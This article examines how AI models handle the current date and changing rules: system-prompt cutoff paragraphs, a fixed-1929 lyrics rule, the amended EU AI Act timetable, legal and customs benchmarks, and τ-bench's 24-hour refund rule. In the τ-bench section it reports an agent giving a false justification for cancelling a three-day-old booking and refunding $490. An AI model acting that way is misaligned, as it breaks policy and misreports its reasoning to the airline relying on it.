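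The published prompt also never states the current date outright. In a 2025 version of Anthropic's *System Prompts*, Claude Opus 4's prompt gave the date in its second sentence, which began "The current date is." In Fable 5.1's prompt, the date appears once, a few lines from the end. Willison thinks the later placement makes sense because of caching. A provider can save the model's processing of the opening text and reuse it for many users, but only up to the first word that differs.

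In the Vietnamese tests, most models kept using the old map when the system prompt gave the date in a bare "Today is" line. Anthropic's sentence also includes an instruction for using the date, so it may work better, but Phan and Nguyen did not test a sentence like that.

Stating the cutoff also helps, since models are bad at guessing their own. But giving a single month could suggest that the model's knowledge is equally good up to that month. Willison notes that Anthropic's documentation gives June 2026 as the cutoff for both Fable 5.1's reliable knowledge and its training data. If Fable 5.1's accuracy declines before its cutoff, as Haiku 5.5's does, its answers about a rule that changed in May may be overconfident.

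### Warnings and neutrality

Anthropic tells the model to answer questions about current matters, such as who holds an office, with its latest information from before the cutoff, say that this may be outdated, and point to web search. This gives the user some warning that, for example, a minister may have resigned since June.

The instruction works only if the model recognizes that a question is about something current, and "Which province is Hòa Hiệp in?" doesn't sound like a question about the news. A warning about events after the cutoff would also not have helped the models that had learned about the Vietnamese reform and still gave the old province.

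A warning also leaves the user to do the checking. That is reasonable in a chat, but "this may be outdated" is little help to a program that must approve or reject a claim.

When someone mentions an event from after June 2026, Fable 5.1 should neither confirm nor deny it unless it can check by searching. This prevents a repeat of Gemini's argument with Karpathy and stops a user from changing a rule just by saying it has changed.

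Staying neutral is harder when the model has to apply the rule. Suppose a landlord writes in December that a law passed in September shortened the notice period for tenants. Fable 5.1 can say that it can't confirm this, but if it then calculates the tenant's last day under the old law, it has in effect assumed that the landlord is wrong. It would do better to give both dates and say which law each depends on.

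Two other instructions are hard to reconcile. The model should mention its cutoff only when relevant, which spares users a disclaimer on every answer. It should also warn them wherever its knowledge "could be superseded," which covers almost any rule, since a legislature could change it. Under Fable 5.1's prompt, the model should also say when it can't verify a specific figure, name or fact it states, and with search off it can verify very few. Elsewhere in that prompt, Anthropic asks for brief disclaimers.

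The model therefore has to estimate how likely a rule is to have changed, and the paragraph doesn't explain how. If a court fee changes only in January, the June 2026 figure still applies in December and needs no warning, but in January 2027 it does need one. If the model gives the same warning in both months, the user can't tell when checking matters.

Anthropic uses nearly the same paragraph for older models and changes the month. In the versions dated November 9, 2026, Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the end of May as the cutoff, and Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026) gives the end of January. On December 1, Opus 4.7 has ten months to allow for and Fable 5.1 has five, but the instruction to do so is no stronger for Opus 4.7.

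Because users can switch models mid-chat, the prompts also include a warning that earlier messages may correctly give a different cutoff. Without it, Opus 4.7 could adopt Fable's June cutoff from the conversation and date its own knowledge five months too late.

### Claude without the app's prompt

Anthropic's updates to these prompts do not apply to its API. An earlier version of Anthropic's *System prompts* gave the current date as an example of the information the app's prompt provides. A developer who tries a question in the Claude app and then sends it through the API may therefore lose the date, the stated cutoff and the instructions about later events.

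Developers can copy the cutoff paragraph into their own prompts, but the published text contains a placeholder, "currentDateTime," where the date should go. If the developer's software does not replace it, the model has a stated cutoff but no current date. The prompt also instructs it to stay neutral about claims concerning anything after the cutoff, which, taken literally, would include a user's claim that it is now 2027. Neutrality is the wrong response to that claim because the current date is certain to be later than the cutoff.

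A model without the app's prompt still has whatever Anthropic taught it in training. Anthropic describes the values and judgment it wants from Claude in a document called Claude's constitution. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic gives no rule for an unknown date, but it asks Claude to match its confidence to the evidence and to admit when it doesn't know something. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude often can't verify who it is talking to or see the wider situation.

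Those principles rule out stating a guessed date as fact, but they don't settle whether a model that is fairly sure it is late 2026 should approve a refund, refuse it or ask the customer for the date.

### Adding one fact from after the cutoff

The cutoff paragraph gives a model general guidance on how to treat later events but doesn't describe any of them. When Anthropic wants a model to know about a specific event, it adds a notice to the prompt.

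The Opus 5 prompt includes a notice about two other Claude models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic released them on June 9, 2026, suspended access on June 12 to comply with US export controls, and restored it on July 1, a day after the government lifted the controls. Opus 5 could not have learned this in training because its cutoff is the end of May. Without the notice, the cutoff paragraph would have required it to tell users that it could neither confirm nor deny these events, even though they were well known and involved its own developer.

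The notice is well written for a model that doesn't know the current date. It gives full dates and links to a statement by Anthropic. The explanation that "Claude knows about them only from this notice" gives the model a reason not to assume the events are made up just because it doesn't recognize them. The notice also warns that things may have changed since, and tells the model to search for newer information if it can.

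The next part of the same prompt contains a phrase that is now out of date, where a full date would have stayed true. It explains that Anthropic's safeguards may redirect a question from Fable to Opus 5, and that the user may be confused because "it's very recent!" Those words were in the July 24 version. Anthropic edited the sentence before them in October and again in November to add newer Fable models, but the words were still there on November 9.

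The earlier notice about who had become US president served the same purpose. Willison explains that without it, Claude 4.6 would deny that Donald Trump was president, because of its early cutoff and its knowledge that he had falsely claimed to have won the 2020 election. Anthropic dropped the notice for Claude 4.7, which had a later cutoff.

Whether a model needs a notice depends on its cutoff, but Anthropic has not given the export-control notice to every model that lacks the facts. The November prompt for Opus 4.7 omits it, although that model's knowledge stops four months earlier than Opus 5's. Fable 5.1's prompt also omits it. That model's stated cutoff, the end of June, covers the suspension and the lifting of the controls but falls one day before Anthropic restored access.

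The same method would work for a change in a rule. An Irish employer that uses Opus 4.7 could add a notice of the lower lead limit, which took effect after the model's cutoff. But the employer can only add notices for changes it knows about.

### The year in the lyrics rule

The other passage about time is a copyright rule, which Willison found to be new in Fable 5.1. Anthropic tells the model not to reproduce song lyrics, poems, or passages from books and articles, even in part. It makes an exception for lyrics and poems "first published before 1929," and gives as examples a Shakespeare sonnet, a Keats ode and the Italian libretto of a Puccini aria. (A recent English translation of the libretto would be a separate work with its own date.)

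Under US law, copyright in a work published in 1929 or the years just after lasts 95 years from publication, provided the owner renewed it, and every term runs to the end of the calendar year. A work published in year Y is therefore protected through December 31 of Y + 95 and becomes free on January 1 of Y + 96. Turned around, in year D,

works are free if their first publication was before D − 95.

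The boundary moves forward by a year every January:

| Year | Free in the United States | Free but refused under the 1929 rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | published before 1929 | none |
| 2025 | published before 1930 | works from 1929 |
| 2026 | published before 1931 | works from 1929 and 1930 |
| 2027 | published before 1932 | works from 1929, 1930 and 1931 |

The fixed year was right in 2024 but two years behind when Anthropic published the prompt in September 2026. "Singin' in the Rain," published in 1929, has been in the public domain since January 1, 2025, and "Georgia on My Mind," from 1930, since January 1, 2026. Under the rule, Fable 5.1 should still decline to reproduce the lyrics of either song. "As Time Goes By," from 1931, will be in the same position on January 1, 2027.

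Some of the affected poems were written long before they were published. Emily Dickinson died in 1886, but a collection of her unpublished poems came out in 1929. A model that goes by the poet's lifetime would reproduce them, which the rule forbids.

The model is too strict here because of an early date that comes from the prompt, not from the model itself. Fixing the boundary at 1929 has the same effect as calculating it correctly while believing the year is 2024. Fable 5.1 has a cutoff of June 2026, so even if it had no date source and assumed the present was its cutoff, it would calculate the right boundary for 2026. In 2027, the same assumption would put the boundary one year behind, while the fixed boundary would be three years behind.

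The fixed year has some advantages. It gives the same result whatever date the model assumes, so nobody can obtain a protected song by telling the model that it is 2050. Applying it also requires no arithmetic. A mistaken refusal usually does little harm, because the user can find the lyrics of a public-domain song elsewhere, whereas the opposite mistake means copying someone's protected work.

But the rest of the rule makes a mistaken refusal hard to correct. A user who asks for "Georgia on My Mind" can point out that it is out of copyright, but Anthropic tells the model to rely on its own information about the work's date rather than the user's claims. Here the user and the model have the same date, 1930, and the error is in the boundary. Anthropic also tells the model to keep declining narrower or reworded requests for the rest of the conversation. Starting a new chat would not help, because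 the same rule would apply.

Fable 5.1 should also decline if it is unsure when a work was first published, and knowing today's date doesn't resolve that doubt. For an obscure song, the model may know the decade but not the year. It would clearly refuse a song from "around 1930" with the boundary at 1929, and it would still decline with the correct boundary for 2026, because the song would then be a borderline case. Updating the year would therefore mostly help with works whose dates the model knows well.

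In the next paragraph, Anthropic words the exception for pictures differently, letting the model draw "public-domain works" without naming a year. That wording never needs an update, but the model needs to know both the law and the date to work out which works qualify. Passages from books and articles have no exception, so the rule, read literally, forbids quoting a paragraph of *Moby-Dick*, from 1851, though it allows a poem from the same year.

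Anthropic could correct the year without retraining a model. It revised the Opus 5 prompt twice between July and November, and revised the prompt for the older Opus 4.7 on the same two days. But someone has to remember to change the year each January, unless a formula replaces the fixed year. Regular revisions can still miss outdated wording, as they did with "very recent".

The published Opus 5 prompt of November 9 has no lyrics rule, so two Claude models in the same app can have different written instructions about the same song on the same day. The models may still behave alike, because the prompt isn't the only thing that affects how they handle copyright.

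### The same poem in another country

The exception names no country, but its fixed copyright year fits only American law. The European Union and the United Kingdom generally protect a poem for the author's life plus seventy years, so the publication date usually doesn't matter there.

For a British user, the 1929 rule can be too lax. It allows Fable 5.1 to reproduce T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* because the poem was published in 1922. The poem has long been in the public domain in the United States, but Eliot died in 1965, so his poems remain under copyright in Britain until the end of 2035. Moving the boundary to 1931 would allow more poems that are still under copyright in Britain.

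The rule can also be stricter than the law in other countries. Dylan Thomas died in 1953, and his 1951 poem "Do not go gentle into that good night" has been in the public domain in Britain since January 1, 2024. Its American copyright lasts until the end of 2046. A British user who asks for the poem in December 2026 would be refused whether the model used the fixed year or the corrected American one. To answer correctly, the model would need to know the country and the year the poet died, as well as today's date.

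## The EU AI Act, whose starting dates can move

The year in Claude's lyrics rule goes out of date on a known day each January, but the starting dates in the European Union's AI Act changed because legislators moved them. Knowing the current date would not have been enough to reveal that change. The Act sets requirements for AI systems according to the harm they could do. Its requirements for "high-risk" systems were due to start on August 2, 2026. An amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them by more than a year.

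### The timetable before and after

The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, but most of it did not apply until later. *Article 113, EU AI Act*, a compliance website's copy of the article that sets the dates, gives the original four-stage schedule. Anything not listed separately, including the high-risk uses named in Annex III, was to apply from August 2, 2026. The rules for high-risk AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I were to apply from August 2, 2027.

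The technical standards companies were supposed to follow were late, and so were the national authorities. On November 19, 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed delaying the high-risk requirements until some months after the Commission declared the standards and guidance ready, or until fixed dates in 2027 and 2028 at the latest. Under that proposal, even a model that knew the current date and had the correct text could not have calculated the starting day without knowing whether and when the Commission had made that declaration.

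The final version has only fixed dates. Negotiators reached a provisional agreement on May 7, 2026, according to the law firm Shumaker's client alert *EU AI Act* (2026). Parliament approved it on June 16 and the Council, which represents the member states, on June 29. The resulting *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) appeared in the Official Journal on July 24 and took effect on July 27.

| Date | Original timetable | Amended timetable |
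|---|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | First bans; AI literacy of staff | Same |
| August 2, 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models; governance; most penalties | Same |
| August 2, 2026 | Everything else, including Annex III high-risk uses | Everything else except high-risk requirements |
| December 2, 2026 | – | Two new bans; marking of AI output by older generators |
| August 2, 2027 | High-risk AI in Annex I products | – |
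| December 2, 2027 | – | Annex III high-risk uses |
| August 2, 2028 | – | High-risk AI in Annex I products |

By the first week of December 2026, everything in the first four rows of the right-hand column applies. The new bans cover AI systems that make intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. Companies whose image, audio, video or text generators were on the market before August 2 had four extra months, until December 2, to start marking the output as artificial. The high-risk requirements do not apply yet.

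### One question, four answers

On December 3, 2026, an employer asks an assistant whether the employer's CV-screening tool must already meet the Act's high-risk requirements. The correct answer is no, because recruitment is one of the uses in Annex III, and the requirements for those uses start on December 2, 2027.

| What the assistant has | Its answer | Effect on the employer |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge up to August 2025, which it takes for the present | "No, not until August 2, 2026" | Right for the wrong reason |
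| The same knowledge and today's date | "Yes, since August 2" | Needless cost |
| Knowledge up to February 2026 and today's date | "Yes, unless the proposed delay passed" | A search, or needless cost |
| The amended text and today's date | "No, not until December 2, 2027" | None |

The first two assistants could be the same model with and without a date in its prompt, and adding the date makes the answer worse. Without it, the model is wrong about both the year and the timetable, but the two errors cancel out. This follows from the inequality in the first section, because the true starting date is later than both the model's assumed current date and the real one. Even so, the employer can see that August 2 has passed and may wrongly conclude that the tool is now illegal.

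An employer who believes the second assistant might stop using the tool or hire consultants to check it. Some of that work would be useful a year later, but perhaps not all. Under the amending regulation, the requirements reach a system first sold before December 2, 2027 only if its design changes significantly from that day on. (A public authority must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case.)

The most useful thing the third assistant can tell the employer is that its information is incomplete. If it dropped the "unless," it could make either of two mistakes. Treating the proposal as law would repeat the mistake *LLMLagBench* made with the lead limit, though here the result would happen to be right. Assuming that the proposal had failed would repeat the second assistant's error. The assistant also could not have predicted the outcome reliably. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a legal article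 written before the vote, expected adoption by the end of 2026. If legislators had taken that long, the original requirements would have applied for several months.

All the errors so far cost money, but the same gaps in knowledge can also lead someone to break the law. Neither the original Act nor the Commission's proposal contained the two new bans, so none of the first three assistants would warn the developer of a "nudification" app about them. The proposal would also have given older generators until February 2, 2027 to mark their output, two months longer than the final text allows. An assistant that mistook the proposal for the law would tell a company in December 2026 that it still had time to comply.

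An outdated version of a law can therefore cause errors in both directions, whereas an outdated date usually causes errors in only one direction for a given rule. This amendment postponed some duties and added others, so an assistant that missed it is too strict about CV screening and too lax about image generators. The first assistant was right by luck, and its answer will eventually be wrong. If the employer buys a newly released screening tool in January 2028 and the assistant still says "not yet," the employer may break the law.

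### The law now and the law at the time

Some questions about a law concern the past. Suppose the employer gave its recruiters no training on the screening tool in the spring of 2026, and asks in December whether it complied with the rule on AI literacy. Before July 27, the Act required employers to ensure that staff who used AI understood it. Since then, employers have only had to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, and they need not guarantee any particular level. An assistant that looks up only the current text would judge the employer's conduct in the spring by a weaker duty than the one that applied at the time.

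If the employer is planning next month's training, the assistant should use the current text. "Do we comply with the AI literacy rule?" could refer to either period even when the assistant knows today's date, so it should ask which one the employer means. For the high-risk requirements, it also needs to ask when the vendor first sold that model of the tool, because that date, rather than today's, decides whether the exception for older systems applies.

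*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) compared the statutes cited in 156,650 Thai court decisions with the text in force on September 1, 2026. In half of the decisions, at least one cited provision had since been amended or repealed. In one case from 2014, a woman had died without a spouse, children or parents, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the social security fund. The court refused because the law did not list siblings as heirs. A 2015 amendment added them, so a model that applied the 2015 text to the 2014 facts would wrongly award the sister the money.

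To measure the effect, Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave 13 open-weight models the provisions each court had relied on, using either the text from the day of the decision or the current text. A panel of three language models graded the answers from 0 to 10 with the rubric that Thai bar examiners use. Using the current text lowered the average score by 0.25 points where a provision had been amended and by 0.79 where it had been repealed. Where nothing had changed, the difference was 0.01.

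Those losses are modest, and most came from weaker reasoning. With the right text, the models' verdicts agreed with the court's only 1.6 percentage points more often for amended law and 4.5 points more often for repealed law. Many amendments change nothing that matters to the case. Of the 759 questions on amended law, 331 involved only new wording, such as "each spouse" in place of "the man and the woman," and for these the current text did not lower scores. On the other 428, it lowered scores by 0.45 points. An assistant doesn't need to ask the user a question when both versions lead to the same answer, but it has to compare them to know that.

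A user may also give all the dates and leave the assistant to decide which one counts. Huang and colleagues describe a dispute that reaches a Chinese court in 2023 over a guarantee from 2016, five years before the Civil Code took effect. The older law normally governs the guarantee, but a new rule can apply retroactively, for example to fill a gap in the old law. The models that often cited the Civil Code in old-law cases still answered over 80% of 16 multiple-choice questions about such principles correctly. More reasoning rarely helped them apply the principles unless the prompt also mentioned timing. With reasoning mode on, one Qwen3 model scored 0.03 out of 1 on old-law cases, and 0.51 when the prompt briefly explained when new law applies to past events.

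A test of legal knowledge should therefore measure several abilities separately. *LexKairos* (2026), another benchmark of Chinese law, tests whether a model can give a version's effective date, identify the version in force at a given time, and judge whether a given version was in force at that time. Such tests are new. Akarajaradwong and colleagues checked 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions and found none that graded models on which version of the law they used.

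### Models and rules that change often

Customs duties change more often than most laws. *Time Present and Time Past* (Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues, August 2026) presents a benchmark of 3,050 questions on 644 official customs documents that Bangladesh issued between 1969 and 2025. Most of the documents are orders that amend earlier orders, so each duty rate is correct only for a certain period. The documents mix Bangla and English, and nearly all give dates in two calendars.

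Nine models answered the questions in three ways: from memory, with up to ten clauses found by search, and with the full documents behind each question. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which newer models have since overtaken. The best average scores were 35% from memory, 58% with search and 68% with the full documents.

The average combines high scores for finding a rule with much lower scores for finding the right version of it. When a question named a single order and asked about its contents, Claude got 94% right with search. When a question gave a date and the model had to choose among several orders, the best score with search was 67%. When the question gave the date only relative to an event, as in "three years later", the best score fell to 48%. Supplying the full documents raised the last two scores to 75% and 68%.

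The models did worst when the prompt contained outdated or otherwise wrong information. In 116 questions, an introductory passage stated the wrong version of a rule, as could happen if a user pasted in an old notice. No model answered more than 28% of these correctly, even with the right documents in the same prompt. With the correct clauses placed above the false passage, the best score was still only 25%.

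The scoring makes these results look somewhat worse than they are. An answer that gave the right duty rate but the wrong starting date, or no date, usually scored zero. But under the same scoring, results were 52% to 75% on the questions that gave a date and had no misleading passage, so the scoring is unlikely to explain most of the drop. The benchmark also has some bad questions. A language model wrote the benchmark's questions, and two experts rated about 95% of them as factually correct.

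In a separate task, the researchers changed one detail in each statement about a rule and showed the statements to the models. With the documents available, the models recognized an average of 91% of the altered statements as wrong, but correctly named the altered detail in only 49%. So an assistant might tell an employer that a deadline looks wrong and then give another wrong deadline.

One of the 22 tasks in *VLegal-Bench* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark on Vietnamese law, has 800 questions about which legal documents amend, replace or repeal others. Every model scored below 28% on it, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did well on recalling individual articles.

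These scores don't show whether models choose superseded laws, because they don't show which wrong answers the models chose. They are also suspiciously uniform. The top score, 27.75%, went to Llama 2 13B, a 2023 model that was among the worst on most other tasks. If the questions have four options, guessing would score about 25%. Either none of the models had useful information about how Vietnamese laws replace each other, or the task has a flaw. The customs benchmark is much better evidence that models have trouble with different versions of the law, because its scores rise when models receive the right documents.

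### Old law in search results

The fourth assistant in the CV example succeeded because it found the amended text. A real search might return something else, since very little of what people wrote about the original timetable has disappeared. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a page on an independent website about the Act, notes that in July 2026 the Act "stopped being the text most guidance still describes." An assistant that searches for the high-risk deadline could find any of these:

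- The copy of Article 113 mentioned above, which still gives the dates from 2024. It advises readers to consult official sources.
- The Mondaq article, which describes the delay as a proposal.
- A draft by the Council of the EU (2026) from February, with additions in bold and deletions struck through. A tool that strips out the formatting would run the old and new wording together.
- A report by ComplexDiscovery, a legal technology news site, which has the new dates right but correctly noted at the time that the amendment was not yet in force.

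Limiting the search to official sources would exclude three of the four but keep the draft, and it would also keep the original Act. Even the amending regulation contains the old dates. Its opening paragraphs, which explain the changes, give August 2, 2026 as the Act's general starting date and August 2, 2027 as the date by which all its rules would apply. Search tools often give a model a short passage instead of a whole document, and a model given this passage would produce an outdated answer from the newest official text. The changes are written as instructions to replace one point of an article with another, which a model must apply to a text it may not have.

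An official document can also make its status clear. The amendment text that the European Parliament (2026) adopted in June includes a note that it replaces Parliament's March amendments and matches the final regulation. A text that incorporates the changes is even easier to use. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dated July 30, shows the changes within the Act itself.

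Ordinary search doesn't help, because it ranks results by meaning and not by date. Two versions of Article 113 are nearly identical in meaning, and a question that mentions August 2026 matches the old one better. Akarajaradwong and colleagues tested a search tool that returns only provisions in force on the relevant day. Compared with searching today's law, this raised scores by 0.11 points for amended law and 0.47 for repealed law, about half of what the models gained when they were given the right provisions directly. But the dated search found the provisions the court had relied on only 48% of the time, and models that seldom searched gained nothing. Of 33 models that used the dated search, including the newest commercial ones, 27 did better than from memory alone and six did worse.

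A model can learn of an amendment made after its cutoff only through search or from the prompt. After finding a page that answers the question, the assistant should also search for amendments to that provision and check whether they had taken effect on the date in question. For the CV tool, this second search leads from Article 113 to Regulation 2026/1744. The answering model should then receive only the version that applies, as in the German study, because the customs benchmark shows how easily a model can follow a wrong version in its prompt.

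A correct result can also become outdated. In the amending regulation, legislators urge the Commission to have standards and guidance ready in time "to avoid further delays," acknowledging that the new dates might slip too. If the employer's software stores "December 2, 2027" and never checks for changes, it could be as wrong in late 2027 as the second assistant was in 2026.

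## Refund windows and age limits as rules that count elapsed time

Unlike the AI Act's requirements, a refund window starts on a different day for each customer, so an assistant needs the time of purchase as well as the current time. A request is within a window of length L if

now − start ≤ L.

An error in the start time or the current time changes the elapsed time by the same amount. For a 24-hour window, an error of a few hours can reverse the decision.

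### The airline rule in τ-bench

In June 2024 Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, introduced τ-bench, a benchmark that includes a rule based on elapsed time. A language model acts as an airline's agent, talks to a simulated customer, and looks up or changes reservations in a database. *τ²-Bench* (2025), which describes the benchmark's second version, includes the agent's full policy. The policy gives the current time as "2024-05-15 15:00:00 EST" and lets a customer cancel if "The booking was made within the last 24 hrs," if the airline has canceled the flight, if the ticket is business class, or if travel insurance covers the reason. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) quotes the 24-hour rule in the same words.

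Similarly, American airlines must either hold a reservation for 24 hours or refund passengers who ask within 24 hours of booking, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Buying a Ticket*.

The simulated booking system does not enforce the policy, and the policy warns the agent about this. If the agent sends a cancellation for a month-old booking, the system carries it out. Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, which introduces the current version of the benchmark, explains that success on the newest tasks depends on whether the agent made the right changes to the database, however polished the conversation was. An agent therefore fails if it wrongly cancels a booking, but it can pass by correctly refusing even if it miscounted the hours. This means a good score doesn't prove that a model can do the arithmetic.

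Sierra released the current version on March 18, 2026, with corrections to the airline, retail and telecom tasks and new tests for banking and voice. When Sierra compared text and voice agents, text agents that reason before answering completed about 85% of tasks. On the much harder banking tasks, GPT-5.2, the best model at launch, completed about 25%, and 40% when it received the exact documents it needed.

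Faults in the original test make older scores look worse. *Benchmark*, a results page from Princeton University's HAL, notes that 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known problems, such as answer keys that contradict the policy. The best agent scored 58.8% on all 50 tasks and 83.1% on the 26 that HAL kept. Some of the discarded tasks required actions on dates that had already passed.

None of these scores isolates the 24-hour rule, but agents have broken it. In one example from *The Agent Knew* (2026), an agent wrote that a booking made on May 12 was "within the last 24 hours from now (May 15, 2024)," then canceled the reservation and refunded $490. *The Agent Knew* labels the statement a false justification. The airline loses the money whether the model miscounted or made up a reason for something it was already going to do, and the conversation alone doesn't show which happened.

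Customers can also misstate when the window began. SASY's *Tau2 Airline Benchmark*, a demonstration page for software that enforces policies, describes a task in which the customer claims to have booked that morning. The agent should instead go by the booking record, which shows the booking is 13 days old.

### A booking stamped in another time zone

Suppose a booking record is timestamped 18:30 on May 14 in UTC, the international reference time, and the airline's clock shows 15:00 on May 15 at UTC−5. That is 20:00 in UTC, so the booking is 25.5 hours old and the agent should refuse to cancel it. An agent that reads the timestamp as local time would count 20.5 hours and cancel the booking, and the airline would refund a fare it was entitled to keep.

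At UTC−5, reading a UTC timestamp as local time makes every booking look five hours newer, which changes the decision only for bookings between 24 and 29 hours old. East of Greenwich, the same mistake makes bookings look older. In Vietnam, at UTC+7, the error is seven hours, so the agent turns away customers whose bookings are between 17 and 24 hours old, and they lose the fare or have to argue for it. The direction of a time-zone error depends on where the clock is, whereas an outdated year always makes a purchase look too recent.

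A time can be ambiguous even with its time zone written next to it. EST means UTC−5, but in May New York is on daylight time (EDT), which is UTC−4. If the person who wrote "15:00 EST" meant the time on a New York clock, the booking in the example is 24.5 hours old, and the agent should still refuse. But a booking stamped 19:30 UTC would be 24.5 hours old if the person meant EST and 23.5 if they meant EDT, so the decision would depend on which they meant.

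The problem can show up with recent bookings. At 15:00 local time, a booking made an hour earlier has a UTC stamp of 19:00, so it appears to be four hours in the future. An agent that gets a negative age should convert both times to UTC and subtract again before concluding, as Gemini might, that the record is faulty.

### Eighteen years on the calendar

Age limits count calendar years:

age = current year − birth year, minus 1 if this year's birthday is still to come.

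Someone born on March 15, 2008, is 18 in December 2026, but a model whose assumed date is a year behind calculates 17. The business loses a sale, or the customer has to prove their age, perhaps by sending an identity document that the business didn't otherwise need. A model that assumes too late a date could make the opposite mistake and approve an alcohol sale to a child, and the seller could face a penalty.

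Even with the correct date, a program can miscalculate a person's age. Someone born on March 15, 2008, turns 18 on March 15, 2026, which is 6,574 days later because the period includes four leap days. A program that divides the days by 365 treats them as 18 on March 11, four days early. Dividing by 365.25 and rounding down gives March 16, a day late. Someone born on February 29, 2008, has no birthday in 2026, so whether they turn 18 on February 28 or March 1 depends on local law.

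### Agents that overlook passing time

In τ-bench, the time stays at 15:00 for the whole conversation. In real use, a customer may reply after two minutes or two days, and information the agent looked up earlier may no longer be true. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents take this into account.

Researchers created 1,864 conversations from 76 scenarios. In each one, the agent had already looked something up and could answer the user's last message from that result or check again. Each conversation had three versions with different gaps before that message. The gaps averaged three seconds, three minutes and three hours in fast-changing scenarios such as stock prices, and three minutes, three days and three months in slow-changing ones such as regulations. At least five people judged whether the agent should check again,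 and the researchers kept the 3,016 of 5,592 versions on which the judgments were clear.

The score is the average of two rates:

score = ½ × (share of needed checks the model made + share of unneeded checks it skipped).

Always checking, never checking and guessing at random each score 50%. Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just above 55%. With a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65%. The timestamps led most models to check more often, both where people wanted a check and where they didn't.

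Most models did no better when the researchers also stated the gap, for example "2 minutes passed," and the few that improved gained at most 4 percentage points, so subtraction was not the main difficulty. The models had the elapsed time but didn't treat it as relevant, much as models in the Vietnamese tests had the date but kept using the old map. Fewer than 4% of the written reasoning traces from models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family contained a timestamp. Models also checked more often in longer conversations, even when the gaps were of similar length, possibly because they used the number of messages as a rough substitute for time.

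A general reminder to be aware of elapsed time had little or no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini considerably but did little for most other models. Training five small open models further on some of the scenarios greatly improved their results on the rest.

The tested models are now old, and the score measures agreement with people's preferences, not the accuracy of the answers. An agent that checked a refund window every time would lose points for unnecessary checks, but an airline might prefer it to one that relied on yesterday's answer.

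### Search agents that drift into the past

An agent can also start with the right date and replace it with one it finds during a search. In *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2026) observed this with RT-QA, a set of 320 questions in Chinese about things that change often, such as the weather, share prices and exhibitions. A program fetches the correct answer from a website when each test runs. The agents' system prompt included the exact time and an instruction to turn words like "yesterday" into dates. Over six days in January 2026, Doubao-Seed-1.8, the best of eight models, answered 46.5% of the questions correctly, and GPT-5.2 answered 41% correctly.

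One question was about which exhibitions were starting "this month" at a city's museum. The only clue to the city was that an organization called the Spring Institute was founded there on October 28, 2025. The agent correctly identified the city as Shenzhen and then searched for exhibitions starting in October 2025, although the date was January 14, 2026.

Zhou and colleagues call this temporal confusion. They attribute 20% of failures to problems with time, but that figure also includes cases where agents searched for a literal date and missed information that a page gave in relative terms. Inadequate searching caused 45% of failures.

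The same confusion could affect a refund. The shopper in the first section who bought a coat on November 20, 2025, might forward an email the shop sent on December 2, 2025, which said 18 days remained to return it. An assistant that mistakes the email's date for today's would approve a return that is a year too late.

It is unclear how much a warning helps. Zhou and colleagues told agents to prioritize the current time over dates they found. They report that agents then answered questions like the museum one more accurately than more complex questions, reversing the usual order. But accuracy on the museum type barely changed, from 40.2% without the warning on January 15 to 40.4% with it on January 20. The order reversed because accuracy on the complex questions fell from 44.1% to 37.3%.

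A separate test on Qwen3-235B gives better evidence that instructions about time help. Accuracy rose from 16% to 28.2% as the researchers added instructions to be aware of the present and to work out relative dates from it. Another instruction, to distinguish past dates in search results from the current time, raised it to 30.6%. That last gain of 2.4 points is small compared with the daily variation in the model's scores in the main test, which ranged from 24.5% to 35.6%.

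### When the date in the prompt goes stale

A platform often gives the date once, at the start of a conversation. That works for a short chat but not for a task that runs past midnight or a conversation resumed a week later. Suppose a customer booked a flight at 15:20 yesterday and asks at 15:00 today whether it is too late to cancel. The agent correctly says there is still time. At 18:00 the customer writes, "Go ahead." If the agent relies on the time in its prompt, or on its own earlier answer, it will cancel a booking that is 26 hours and 40 minutes old.

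Whether a customer is still owed a refund can depend on whether the window is measured to the customer's request or to their confirmation. The US Department of Transportation's rule refers to the passenger's request, while the τ-bench policy requires the agent to get an explicit "yes" before changing a booking. A customer who asks to cancel with 20 minutes left should not lose the refund because the agent took 25 minutes to ask for confirmation. A customer who only asked about the deadline before it passed has a weaker claim. The airline should specify in its policy which moment counts, and the agent needs the time of each message to apply that policy.

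Adding a timestamp to each message is better than changing the date at the top of the prompt, which would make the provider reprocess everything after it and remove the agent's record of when it gave its earlier answers. Since models often fail to use timestamps, the agent's software should also recheck the window immediately before any cancellation.

An agent's own notes can become outdated in the same way. The note "Booked yesterday, still refundable" is false by the next day. A note with exact times, such as "Booked May 14, 18:30 UTC; refundable until May 15, 18:30 UTC", stays true however long the task takes.

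### Leaving the subtraction to code

Because the rule is only a subtraction and a comparison, ordinary code can apply it the same way every time. Some developers instead leave a simplified comparison to the model. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) includes an agent prompt that has the model check whether the booking was created after 15:00 on May 14, exactly 24 hours before the fixed current time. This makes the reasoning easy to inspect, but the example's creation time, 18:30, has no time zone. If it is in UTC, the check wrongly approves the booking.

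A lookup tool can instead return the result of the elapsed-time check. *AgenticQwen* (2026) describes a design for training tasks in which the tool's output includes "within_24_hours": false, and the model has to refuse and explain why. The model could still misread or ignore that output.

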